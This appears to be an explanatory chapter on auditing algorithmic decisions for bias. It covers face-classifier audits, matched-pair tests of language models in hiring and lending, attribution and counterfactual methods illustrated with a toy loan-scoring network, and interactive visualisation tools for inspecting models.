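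Their own collection contained official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They chose these countries for their populations' skin colour and the number of women in parliament. A dermatologist made the final decision on each person's skin type, using a six-point medical scale. In April and May 2017 they ran the photographs through systems from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. The table gives each system's error rate for each group, as a percentage.

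| | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 | 6.3 |
| Face++ | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 | 10.0 |
| IBM | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 | 12.1 |

Microsoft could truthfully have advertised an accuracy of almost 94 percent. Comparing women with men, or darker faces with lighter ones, would have revealed a problem but understated it, because the errors were concentrated among darker-skinned women.

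To check whether worse photographs from the African countries explained the results, Buolamwini and Gebru repeated the comparison within South Africa, whose parliament had sharp, consistent photographs of people with a wide range of skin types. They found the same pattern, and all of Microsoft's errors in the South African set were on darker-skinned women. They do not conclude that skin colour itself caused the errors, because it may be correlated with face shapes or styles of dress and hair that were rare in the training data.

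In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) retested the systems to find out whether naming the companies had led to improvements. All three companies had released new versions within seven months of the first audit. Their error rates had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points for darker-skinned women and by 5.72 to 8.3 points overall. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, misclassified 31.37 and 22.50 percent of darker-skinned women, respectively.

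This is good but not conclusive evidence that publicity works. Nobody had measured Amazon and Kairos in 2017, so there is no record of whether they were also improving. The second audit used the same photographs as the first, so companies that knew about them could have tuned their systems to them.

### Language models as recruiters and loan officers

Matched-pair tests work well on language models because an auditor can submit tens of thousands of applications without taking up employers' time. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) took about 6,000 real American job advertisements and created four pairs of fictional candidates for each. The two candidates in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white one. They prompted fourteen models to act as a hiring manager and output "yes" or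 "no" to a phone interview for each candidate.

Across 24,024 pairs, GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, chose only the white-named candidate in 953 and only the Black-named one in 443, a gap of 2.12 percentage points. This is somewhat larger than the 1.6-point gap that a large field experiment found among human recruiters at big American companies. Because the four pairs that share an advertisement are not independent, Gao and colleagues also resampled whole advertisements 2,000 times, which gave an interval of 1.82 to 2.43 points.

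Nine of the thirteen later models significantly favoured Black names, by 0.37 to 3.01 points, and the other four showed no clear difference. Running fourteen tests makes a false positive more likely, and under a stricter threshold that allows for this, two of the nine results are no longer significant. Gao and colleagues suspect that companies' efforts to train bias out of their models overcorrected and then stabilised, but they did not test that explanation, and they had only one earlier model for comparison.

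For loans, the gaps can be much larger. Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in the Reasons*, built 8,373 pairs of mortgage applications from American lending records. The applications in each pair had the same finances, but one placed the home in a mostly minority neighbourhood and the other in a comparable mostly white one. Three of the four language models tested refused the minority-neighbourhood applications significantly more often, by up to 20.6 percentage points. The models also had to give reasons for refusals, and these matched the real lenders' reasons poorly, often slightly worse for the minority neighbourhoods. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that auditors should check the reasons as well as the approval rates. Their applications came from people real lenders had turned down, so the gap among ordinary applicants could be quite different.

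### How outside audits go wrong

A matched pair tests only what the auditor changes. The invented lender's network does not receive names, so changing the name on an application would have no effect, and an auditor might miss the ethnic bias that enters through the postcode. Changing the postcode would reveal its effect, but not whether it is a fair measure of risk or a stand-in for ethnicity.

Names have the opposite problem of carrying too much information, since they hint at education, income and citizenship as well as race. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) tried to separate some of these signals. They gave 2,484 anonymous résumés twelve identities each (two genders and six ethnic groups) and asked five models to estimate a salary. Estimates for the male versions averaged 0.98 to 2.82 percent higher, but the wording also differed, with terms such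 as "decisive" in the male versions and "empathetic" in the female ones. In a separate test with 300 résumés, where the name, title and pronouns had a detectable effect, they accounted for roughly a third to three fifths of the gap, and the adjectives and phrases accounted for the rest.

Keita and colleagues also checked whether models recognised the identities. Four models recognised the Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic versions almost every time, but the Native American versions only 48 percent of the time and the white versions only 8 percent. An auditor who skips this check may mistake a model's failure to recognise an identity for fairness.

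Even a clear difference in outputs can have more than one cause. Stanford HAI's *Using Algorithm Audits to Understand AI* (2022) describes a 2013 study by Latanya Sweeney of Harvard, who searched for 2,184 names and found that Black-sounding ones brought up far more advertisements suggesting an arrest record. The advertisements would look the same whether Google had targeted those names deliberately or its system had learned from users who clicked on such advertisements more often.

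With language models, the way the auditor asks the question can matter as much as the applicant's identity. Keita and colleagues cite a study in which acceptance rates shifted across 820 versions of the instructions. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) gave five models applicants for jobs, loans and emergency care who differed only in name, and asked the models to rate, accept or rank them. After correcting for the number of tests, they found no significant difference in any of the 36 planned comparisons. But being first on the list moved a candidate up by 0.11 places, about twice the effect of any ethnic group, though the data were too noisy to be sure that it was larger.

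To interpret their negative result, Vohra and Ravikiran planted artificial biases in the rankings and checked whether their method found them. It measured a bias of 0.5 places as 0.48, but could not reliably detect one of 0.1. An earlier study had reported a ranking penalty of 0.067 places. Vohra and Ravikiran could rule out a penalty of that size for Black job applicants, but not in lending or emergency care. Most audits that report "no bias found" would be more useful if they also stated what size of bias they could rule out.

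They also found that models recognise obvious tests. When four candidates had identical files apart from their names, the models always ranked them equal and, when asked afterwards what the request was for, usually described it as a test of fairness or bias. The same happened when only a hobby differed. Such a test provides almost no information about how a model would rank real candidates, who never have identical files. Vohra and Ravikiran avoided this problem by mixing strong and weak applications and balancing the mix so that each ethnic group had equally good files overall. An auditor with white-box access could also try steering, which changes the model's activations without changing the application.

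Their result for loans seems to conflict with that of Agarwal and colleagues. A direct comparison is risky because the two teams used different models and instructions. They also changed different details, one using names and the other neighbourhoods, and a model could well ignore an applicant's name but still penalise the address. The neighbourhood test is the relevant one for the lender in this example.

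The samples also limit how far the results generalise. Vohra and Ravikiran had only 12 basic applications for each kind of decision, and Keita and colleagues took their résumés from a public collection sourced from a résumé-building website. Thousands of queries make the estimate for those applications very precise, but don't make the applications more like those real people submit. ProPublica studied real defendants, but all of them came from one Florida county.

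The system may also change after the audit, as the face-labelling systems did within months. Language models can return different answers to identical requests, even at the setting meant to remove randomness. Auditors can repeat some requests unchanged to measure this variation, and treat a difference between groups as real only if it exceeds this variation. Vadlamani and colleagues argue for continuous monitoring, because both the applicants and the model change. But repeated testing needs stricter thresholds, because a perfectly fair lender that faced an independent test every month at the 5 percent level would have a 46 percent chance of failing at least one in a year.

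These tests can require many queries; Keita and colleagues planned 1,490,400. Where a company limits queries, matching inputs greatly reduces the number needed. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a gap like GPT-3.5-turbo's, an auditor would need roughly 1,000 matched pairs, or 2,000 queries. With two unmatched groups and an acceptance rate near half, the same audit would take more than 17,000 queries.

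## Explaining one decision by its inputs

Group statistics and matched pairs can show that the lender penalises some postcodes, but the refused applicant wants to know why the network gave them a score of −1. Most methods produce an input attribution, a score for how much each input contributed to one output. A counterfactual explanation instead identifies changes to the inputs that would have led to approval. All of these methods compare the applicant with someone else, real or imaginary, and the choice of comparison can change the explanation completely.

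### Gradient saliency

The simplest attribution is the gradient, the rate at which the score changes when one input changes very slightly and the others stay fixed. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used it to find the pixels that mattered most to an image classifier. Near a particular image x₀, they approximate the network's score f with a linear formula:

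f(x) ≈ w·x + b, where w is the gradient of f at x₀

Each number in w corresponds to one pixel, or to one colour channel of a pixel. The larger the number, the more a small change to that pixel would affect the score. Plotting the sizes of these numbers as an image gives a "saliency map". Computing them takes one backward pass through the network, as in training, so it normally requires white-box access.

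For the refused applicant, *i* − 2*m* is −2, so the income unit is off, and a tiny change in either input leaves it off. The gradient is therefore 0 for income, 0 for missed payments and −1 for the postcode rating. These numbers are correct, but telling the applicant that their missed payments did not matter would be a serious mistake. The missed payments lowered *i* − 2*m* so far below zero that a slightly better record would not turn the unit on. For the reference applicant, whose income unit is on, the gradient is 2 for income and −4 for missed payments.

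### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate the same problem with the function 1 − max(0, 1 − x). It rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 2, but it is flat at 2, so the gradient there gives x no credit for the rise. Their solution, integrated gradients, starts from a baseline input x′, moves in a straight line to the actual input x, and adds up the gradients along the way. For input k, the attribution is

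IGₖ = (xₖ − x′ₖ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xₖ dα

where α is the fraction of the journey completed. Suppose the baseline is the reference applicant. Income then falls from 4 to 2 while missed payments rise from 0 to 2, so *i* − 2*m* equals 4 − 6α, and the income unit is on for only the first two thirds of the way.

- Income: −2 × 2 × 2/3 = −2.67
- Missed payments: 2 × −4 × 2/3 = −5.33
- Postcode: 1 × −1 = −1

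The attributions add up to −9, the difference between the applicants' scores of −1 and 8. Sundararajan and colleagues call this property completeness. They also require any two networks with identical outputs to receive identical attributions. The rival lender from the first section has an income unit with different activations but produces the same scores, so it would give its applicants the same explanation. For a large network, software approximates the integral with 20 to 300 gradient calculations.

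The choice of baseline matters more than any of this. Sundararajan and colleagues suggest an input with a score near zero, such as a black picture for images. An applicant with zero for all three inputs fits this description, because the lender gives them a score of exactly 0. But the income unit never turns on along the straight line from this baseline to the refused applicant, so the attributions are 0, 0 and −1, and the refusal is attributed entirely to the postcode. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) warns that all-zero baselines can mislead because the meaning of zero may be arbitrary. In this example, zero is the best possible value for missed payments but the worst for income.

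Sundararajan and colleagues defended their method partly by arguing that it was the only one with certain desirable properties. Other researchers found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) gives four sets of conditions that only this method satisfies, but none of these results determines which baseline an auditor should use.

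### LIME

An auditor without access to gradients can estimate something similar from outputs alone. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. It generates many variations of the input, collects the system's outputs for them, and fits a simple formula g to the results. The formula minimises

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g), with π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²)

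The sum runs over the variations z, and D is the distance of each variation from the original input x. Closer variations count for more, and the width σ controls how quickly the weight falls with distance. The penalty Ω keeps the formula short, for example by limiting it to ten words or image patches.

In one test, a classifier distinguished posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94 percent accuracy. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words from the message headers, such as "Posting" and "Host", a problem that accuracy alone would not have revealed. "Posting" appeared in 22 percent of the training examples, almost all of them about atheism.

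A simplified version of LIME works for the lender example. It fits a straight-line formula to every whole-number combination of inputs within a fixed distance of the refused applicant, giving each combination equal weight.

| Neighbours included | Income | Missed payments | Postcode | Formula's score for the applicant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within 1 step on each input (27 combinations) | 0.33 | −0.33 | −1.00 | −0.78 |
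| Within 2 steps on each input (125 combinations) | 0.60 | −0.92 | −0.80 | −0.16 |

Widening the neighbourhood changes the input with the steepest slope from the postcode to missed payments. The formula for the wider neighbourhood also gets the applicant's own score wrong by 0.84 points. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a linear formula may not be faithful if the model bends sharply near the input, and suggest reporting how well the formula fits the variations. The actual LIME method also samples its variations at random, and *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) points out that this makes the explanation uncertain.

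### Shapley values

Lloyd Shapley devised a way to divide the earnings of a group among its members, according to what each adds when people join in a random order. To apply it to a decision, researchers treat the inputs as the members and the score as the earnings. Let v(S) be the score when the inputs in set S have the applicant's values and the rest have the reference applicant's. With n inputs, the Shapley value of input k is

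φₖ = Σ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! × [v(S ∪ {k}) − v(S)]

where the sum covers every set S that leaves out k. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before k.

The auditor starts with the reference applicant, who scores 8, and swaps in the refused applicant's values one at a time. If income changes first, it lowers the score by 4 points, and missed payments then lower it by another 4. If missed payments change first, they lower the score by 8 points and turn off the income unit, so the lower income then has no effect. The two orders are equally common, so the average effects are −2 for income and −6 for missed payments. The postcode always lowers the score by 1 point, so the total is again −9.

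Integrated gradients gave −2.67 and −5.33 for income and missed payments because they change all the inputs together. Sundararajan and colleagues describe a starker case, in which the output is the smaller of two numbers. When the first number rises from 0 to 1 and the second from 0 to 3, integrated gradients credit the first with the whole increase of 1, while Shapley values credit each with half. The researchers concede that preferring one answer seems "somewhat subjective".

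In *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence*, Datta, Sen and Zick explain why changing one input at a time is not enough. Suppose a system approves only people who are both old and rich. For someone young and poor, changing only age or only income would not change the result, yet both matter. For more than half of the 19,537 people tested from a standard income-prediction dataset, no single input could change the classification. Quantitative Input Influence (QII) therefore replaces sets of inputs, usually with random values from the population, and uses Shapley values to divide the effect among the inputs.

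Datta and colleagues also let the auditor choose what to explain. If the auditor counts approval as 1 and refusal as 0, and uses the reference applicant's values as replacements, missed payments get −2/3, while income and the postcode get −1/6 each. The postcode lowers the score by half as many points as income on average, but it is equally responsible for the refusal, because either can push a borderline application below the cut-off.

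The best-known method of this kind is SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built around the average prediction instead of one reference applicant. They proved that among explanations that add up contributions from the inputs, only Shapley values have three properties:

- The contributions add up to the model's actual output.
- An input that is missing gets no credit.
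- If a model changes so that an input contributes at least as much as before in every combination, its attribution does not fall.

LIME's usual settings do not guarantee the first or third property, but Lundberg and Lee found a weighting that makes a LIME-style formula produce Shapley values. Their version, Kernel SHAP, estimates the values from a sample of combinations. An exact calculation needs eight combinations for the lender's three inputs but more than a million for twenty.

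Lundberg and Lee's uniqueness proof takes the method of removing an input as given. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) shows that there are several such methods and that they produce very different results. It argues that this makes the uniqueness result meaningless in practice.

### Inputs that go together

Suppose half of the lender's applicants are identical to the refused applicant and half to the reference applicant. The average score is then 3.5, and the attributions have to explain a shortfall of 4.5 points. There are two common ways to fill in an input that the calculation treats as unknown. Marginal Shapley values draw it from the whole population, regardless of the known inputs, while conditional Shapley values draw it only from people who share those inputs.

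| Version | Income | Missed payments | Postcode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | −1.0 | −3.0 | −0.5 |
| Conditional | −1.5 | −1.5 | −1.5 |

In this population, anyone with an income of 20,000 euros also has two missed payments and a postcode rating of 2. Any one of these facts reveals the others, so the conditional version gives all three equal credit. If the lender also recorded ethnicity, and ethnicity divided applicants in the same way, it would get a quarter of the credit even if its weight in the network were zero.

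Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional averages and used marginal ones as an easier approximation. In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) argue that SHAP should have been defined with marginal averages. They distinguish a person's real characteristics, which may be linked in many ways, from the numbers entered into the model. An auditor can change one of those numbers without changing the others, and the marginal version measures the effect of doing so.

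Others see some value in the conditional version. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) notes that some researchers want to credit an input that influences the result only indirectly, which could help an auditor looking for stand-ins for ethnicity. The marginal version also has the drawback of requiring scores for combinations that nobody in this population has, such as an income of 40,000 euros with two missed payments. A large network may behave strangely on inputs unlike any in its training data. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) offers a third version, which separates an input's direct effect from its effect through other inputs, but the auditor has to know which characteristics cause which.

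Researchers have not settled which version to use. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes the conditional version as standard and aims to estimate it better. For an applicant contesting a refusal, the marginal version is safer because it never attributes the refusal to an input that the network does not use. An auditor who suspects that the postcode is a proxy for ethnicity can apply QII to the gap in approval rates between ethnic groups. If the gap shrinks when the auditor replaces everyone's postcode rating with a random one, the postcode is causing part of it.

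### Counterfactual explanations

The applicant may care more about getting a loan than about how the nine points are divided among the inputs. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed telling people which input values would have produced a different result if everything else had stayed the same. They wanted these explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it or get a better one next time. The EU's Court of Justice has since treated such information as one possible way to explain a decision.

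To find a counterfactual x′, Wachter and colleagues keep the weights fixed and search for the input that solves

min over x′, max over λ: λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term penalises distance from the desired score y′, and the second penalises changes to the applicant. The search raises λ until the score is close enough to the target. A gradient search that started from the refused applicant would lower the postcode rating to 1 and then get stuck at a score of 0. Wachter and colleagues start from several random points to reduce this risk, and the different solutions can serve as alternative explanations.

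The lender's network is simple enough to solve by hand. The score reaches 4 with any of these changes:

- an income of 65,000 euros, with nothing else changed: 2 × (6.5 − 4) − 1 = 4
- no missed payments and an income of 25,000 euros: 2 × 2.5 − 1 = 4
- no missed payments and a postcode rating of 1: 2 × 2 − 0 = 4

To choose the closest, Wachter and colleagues add up the changes after dividing each by the input's median absolute deviation (MAD), a measure of how much it typically varies:

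d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

If the MAD is 10,000 euros for income and 1 for each of the other inputs, the three distances are 4.5, 2.5 and 3, so the second option is closest. If incomes vary more, with a MAD of 30,000 euros, the distances become 1.5, 2.17 and 3. The first option is then closest, and the lender would tell the same applicant to more than triple their income. The formula fails if more than half of applicants have no missed payments, because the MAD for that input is then zero and the formula divides by it.

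The choice of distance strongly affected the explanations Wachter and colleagues generated for a small network that predicts law students' grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance exam score. With plain squared distance, some explanations changed a student's race to 0.3 or −0.4, although the data used only 0 for white and 1 for Black. When they forced race to be 0 or 1, the search returned earlier grade averages such as −1.6 and 8.4. Dividing by the MAD gave sensible exam scores and left the earlier grades unchanged. For both Black students in the example, the explanations reached an average predicted grade by raising the exam score and changing the student's race to white.

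A counterfactual that changes someone's race proves that the network's output depends on race, but the network may also use race when a counterfactual leaves it unchanged. The explanations for the three white students never mentioned race, although the same network used it. Similarly, the lender could tell the refused applicant to earn 65,000 euros without mentioning that 60,000 would have been enough with a postcode rating of 1.

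### Changes a person can make

A borrower cannot undo a missed payment, although it may eventually disappear from the record. *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (2026) reports an argument that a counterfactual shows people where they need to get to but not how to get there. Researchers use "recourse" for a change that a person could actually make. *Diverse and Plausible Algorithmic Recourse via Tractable Recourse Distributions* (2026) requires recourse to leave fixed traits alone, move other inputs only in permitted directions, and respect cause and effect. The change should also be small and involve few inputs.

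Wachter and colleagues treated inputs as independent because a lender would find it very hard to build an accurate causal model and explain it to the public. This assumption is reasonable when the applicant is checking the record for errors, since correcting a wrong income figure does not change the postcode. It works less well as advice, because an applicant with a clean record might raise their income to 25,000 euros by taking a better-paid job in another town, where their postcode rating would rise to 3. Their score would then be 2 × 2.5 − 2 = 3, and the lender would refuse them again.

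*Does Predictive Fairness Imply Recourse Fairness?* (2026) measures how large a recommended change is, how many inputs it involves, and how far it goes past the cut-off. All three of the lender's counterfactuals score exactly 4, so none of them would succeed if the cut-off were slightly higher. The paper also checks whether the recommended profile resembles people in the training data, because a profile can score well without being realistic.

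A lender could show several options, since an applicant who expects a pay rise needs different advice from one who is about to move house. Wachter and colleagues prefer a varied set to a single "closest" answer. But someone has to choose the set, and a lender that wants to avoid questions about postcodes can leave out every option that mentions them. An auditor should therefore ask for the rule that generated the options.

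### Why the answers disagree

| Method | Income | Missed payments | Postcode | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | 0 | −1 | Which very small changes would move the score? |
| LIME, within 2 steps | 0.60 | −0.92 | −0.80 | How do scores vary among broadly similar applicants? |
| Integrated gradients, from the reference applicant | −2.67 | −5.33 | −1 | Where does the 9-point gap come from if all inputs change together? |
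| Shapley values, from the reference applicant | −2 | −6 | −1 | Where does the gap come from if inputs change one at a time, in every order? |
| Counterfactual (one of several) | Rise to 25,000 euros | Fall to 0 | No change | What would have led to approval? |

Every row is correct, but the rows measure different things. The gradient and LIME rows are slopes, in points per step, and the next two are shares of a difference. A small share can still decide the outcome, as the postcode's single point did for applicants with no missed payments and incomes between 20,000 and 25,000 euros.

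People who use these methods at work often run into such conflicts. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and financial companies. Twenty-two almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. They cared about which inputs ranked highest, in what order, and whether each counted for or against the outcome. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

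Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods (LIME, Kernel SHAP and four based on gradients) on four datasets. For a neural network trained on the COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the inputs in partly opposite orders for multiple defendants. The methods generally disagreed more on German loan applications, which had 20 inputs compared with 7 in COMPAS, and more still on news articles, where most pairs placed fewer than a tenth of the top words in the same position. On images, LIME and Kernel SHAP agreed closely about which patches mattered, but the gradient methods barely agreed about individual pixels.

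In a follow-up survey, about two dozen researchers and practitioners chose between conflicting explanations of COMPAS predictions. In 86 percent of responses, they used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to choose. They chose Kernel SHAP in about two thirds of the disagreements that included it. The survey was small, but it is worrying that people may choose an explanation because its method is popular.

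Newer work suggests that many of these conflicts are not contradictions. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) argues that a disagreement is informative only if the methods share a baseline, a path from it to the input, a way of varying the inputs and a way of scoring partial inputs. It recommends first checking that both methods explain the same output. *GRANITE* (2026) divides the data into regions where inputs interact less or are less correlated, which makes the methods agree more. For the lender, the natural boundary between regions is *i* = 2*m*. Above it, each extra 10,000 euros adds 2 points and each missed payment subtracts 4, so the methods have much less to disagree about.

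Attribution methods still disagree somewhat on ordinary credit data. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) found that SHAP and LIME shared 8 of their 10 top inputs for a credit-risk model but ranked them quite differently. LIME's top input, whether the person owned their home, came eleventh under SHAP. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) shows that two models can make the same predictions and still get different SHAP attributions. A lender that replaced its model could therefore give an applicant the same decision with a different explanation. Even agreement between methods would not prove their attributions correct, which would have to be tested separately against the model's behaviour.

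### Language models

A language model used to decide loan applications processes each application as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and may write a long answer, so the auditor first has to decide which output to explain. For a one-word decision, the score of "approve" is enough. For longer answers, *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) keeps the response fixed and attributes it to the tokens in the prompt. Grad-ELLM, from *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026), attributes each generated token in turn and then combines the results.

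Gradient methods still work if the auditor has the weights, and they need relatively little computation. The main difficulty is choosing a baseline, since text has no obvious equivalent of a black picture. Earlier software used a string of zeros or padding, but *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) points out that the model never learned to treat these as missing information. The paper's model, Steerling, learned during training to fill in masked words, so a mask is a meaningful baseline for it. Most language models write one token after another and never learn such a mask.

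*Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) notes that commercial services generally do not provide gradients. LIME and Shapley methods need only outputs, but they require many queries for long text. In a Shapley calculation for a 500-token application, each order in which the tokens are added takes about 500 queries. Scoring whole sentences instead of tokens reduces this number. Removing words can also produce nonsense, and *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) describes alternatives such as filling the gaps with words that fit the remaining text. Deciding how to fill the gaps again raises the choice between marginal and conditional values.

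Attribution is also weaker when the evidence is spread across many inputs. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) compared methods on the open-weight model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Every method except the paper's own did much worse on film reviews, where many words together convey the opinion. A loan application with a dozen mildly bad signs could cause the same problem.

Counterfactual tests carry over best to the new technology because, like the matched pairs described earlier, they need no gradients or baseline. An auditor who edits the income in an application has to change it everywhere it appears. If one paragraph gives a salary of 65,000 euros and another includes a payslip for 20,000, the test measures how the model handles contradictions instead of its response to income.

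Researchers have also extended attribution beyond the inputs. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) uses methods related to those above to score a language model's internal representations and weights. In the lender's model, this would mean scoring h1 and h2 as well as income, missed payments and the postcode.

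## Using interactive visual systems to explore a network

Interactive visual systems help an auditor who has a model and some data but does not yet know where the problem is. The auditor can use them to find scores worth explaining, then use an attribution to explain each one. A static chart gives one view of the data, chosen by whoever drew it. In an interactive system, selecting cases in one chart highlights the same cases in all the others, which designers call linked views. The auditor can also filter out irrelevant cases, compare two side by side, and change an input to see what happens to the output. Many designers follow the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman's 1996 advice: "overview first, zoom and filter, then details-on-demand".

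### An inspection from overview to test

Suppose an auditor loads six of the lender's applicants, all with a postcode rating of 1.

| Applicant | Income *i* | Missed payments *m* | h1 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| B | 3 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| C | 4 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| D | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| E | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| F | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

A table of thousands of applicants would be too long to read, so the auditor starts by plotting score against income. D, E and F form a flat row at the bottom because they all score 0, even though the highest income among them is double the lowest. The auditor draws a box around the row. A linked bar chart shows that all three have two missed payments, and a linked chart of activations shows that their income unit is off. This suggests the hypothesis that the lender ignores the income of anyone with two missed payments.

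To test the hypothesis, the auditor opens F's record and raises the income. At 50,000 euros the score rises to 2, and at 60,000 it reaches 4 and the lender approves the loan. The hypothesis was wrong, because the lender ignores income only up to 20,000 euros for each missed payment. No chart of these six people could have shown this, because nobody in the data with two missed payments earned more than 40,000 euros.

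### Tools for inputs and outputs

Google released the What-If Tool in 2018 for exploring models interactively. With only black-box access to a model, the user can plot a dataset, edit one person's values and run the model again. If the data include the true outcomes, the user can also move the cut-off for each group and see how the error rates change. Kaur (2024) lists it with Microsoft's Responsible AI Toolbox and IBM's AI Fairness 360 as toolkits with various interactive features.

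The What-If Tool can also find the most similar person in the data who got the opposite decision. For the refused applicant from the first section, that would be A, who has the same income but no missed payments and a better postcode rating. The comparison is realistic because A is a real person. But a search over all possible inputs found a closer alternative, an income of 25,000 euros and no missed payments, a combination that nobody in this small dataset has.

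The Language Interpretability Tool, which Google released in 2020, does similar work for models that process text. A user can rewrite a sentence, see how the prediction changes, view the attribution for each word, and compare two models on the same text.

These tools generally show one output for each input, whereas a language model can answer the same prompt differently every time. In *Beyond One Output*, Reif, Yang and colleagues (2026) built GROVE, which merges many answers to one prompt into a graph. Each answer is a path through the graph, and paths meet where the answers share wording. When they asked a model for biographies of an invented historical figure, the graph made it obvious that most of the characters were called Elara.

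Reif and colleagues compared the graph with a plain list of answers in three experiments, with 47, 44 and 40 participants. The graph helped people judge more accurately which of two sets of answers was more varied, but they did better with the list when they had to find specific differences between two sets or understand one set in detail. If a lender used a language model to write refusal letters, an auditor could use the graph to see whether most letters gave the same stock reason, but would have to read the letters to check whether the reason was true.

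### Tools for activations

With white-box access, an auditor can look at what happens between input and output. In 2015, Jason Yosinski and colleagues published the Deep Visualization Toolbox, which displays the activations in an image network while the user moves objects in front of a webcam. They found a unit that responded to faces, although the training labels had no category for faces, and could watch its response shift as a face moved across the picture. Live input lets a user test a guess about a unit within seconds.

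Facebook's ActiVis, introduced in the first section, lets users compare groups by linking a diagram of the model to a table of average activations. In the six-person example, the income unit averages 2.33 for the approved applicants and 0 for the refused ones. This difference would lead an auditor to the right unit, but it wouldn't explain why the unit was off, which depends on both income and missed payments.

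LSTMVis, a tool Hendrik Strobelt and colleagues published in 2018, visualises an older type of language network that reads text one word at a time and carries a set of numbers forward as its memory. The user selects a phrase, and the tool finds the numbers that stay high throughout it. It then searches for other passages with the same pattern. If all the matches are inside quotation marks, for example, the user can hypothesise that those numbers track whether text is quoted.

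Most language models now use attention, a mechanism that determines how much each word draws on the others. *ConceptViz* (Li, Wen et al., 2025) describes how researchers turned to tools such as BertViz, which display these amounts, called attention weights. The displays are attractive because they seem to show which words the model is using, but researchers disagree about whether attention weights are a reliable explanation, and a large model has too many sets of them to follow. *Interpretation Meets Safety* (Lee, Cho et al., 2025) notes that people often combine the weights to make them manageable, sometimes simply by averaging them.

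### Drawing what a unit responds to

Trying a few pictures on a unit reveals only how it responds to those pictures. Feature visualisation works in the other direction, by searching for an input that activates the unit strongly. The weights stay fixed, and the search changes the input in small steps:

x ← x + η∇a(x)

Here a(x) is the unit's activation, ∇a(x) is its gradient with respect to the input, and η is the step size. For images, the search usually starts from random noise.

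The lender's income unit shows two ways the search can fail. For the reference applicant, who has an income of 4 and no missed payments, the gradient is 1 for income and −2 for missed payments. A step of size 1 raises the activation from 4 to 9, but it produces an impossible applicant with an income of 5 and minus two missed payments. If the search starts from the refused applicant, the gradient is zero, so the search never moves.

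The search can also produce impossible images. It tends to cover the picture with repeated patterns that activate the unit strongly but look like nothing in a photograph. Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) describe several remedies in *VITAL*. Researchers can penalise large differences between neighbouring pixels, blur the image, or require the pattern to still activate the unit when the image shifts slightly. Another approach adjusts the image's frequencies instead of its pixels. MACO, one of the best recent methods, keeps the strength of each frequency at the level of a typical photograph and changes only where the patterns fall.

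VITAL aims to give the generated image's activations the same spread of values as those of real reference images throughout the network, rather than to maximise activation. Suppose one pattern detector produces the values 3, 6, 5 and 4 at four places in the generated image, and 0, 0, 1 and 8 in a real one. VITAL matches the values by rank, so the targets for the generated image are 0, 8, 1 and 0. The average squared difference is (9 + 4 + 16 + 16)/4 = 11.25, and the search changes the image to reduce it. The pattern then becomes strong in one place and fades elsewhere, as in the real image.

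For units inside the network, VITAL also weights each activation by how much it contributed to the unit under study. Otherwise, a picture for a unit that detects animals' ears might include a lot of grass, because animals often stand on grass.

VITAL's pictures are much easier to recognise than MACO's. Görgün and colleagues used a separate model to label pictures generated for ResNet50, a common image network. The model's top label was correct for 67 percent of VITAL's pictures, 13 percent of MACO's and 69 percent of real photographs. In a study, 58 people rated how well pictures matched a word or a set of photographs, and described other pictures in their own words. VITAL did better than the other methods on all three tasks.

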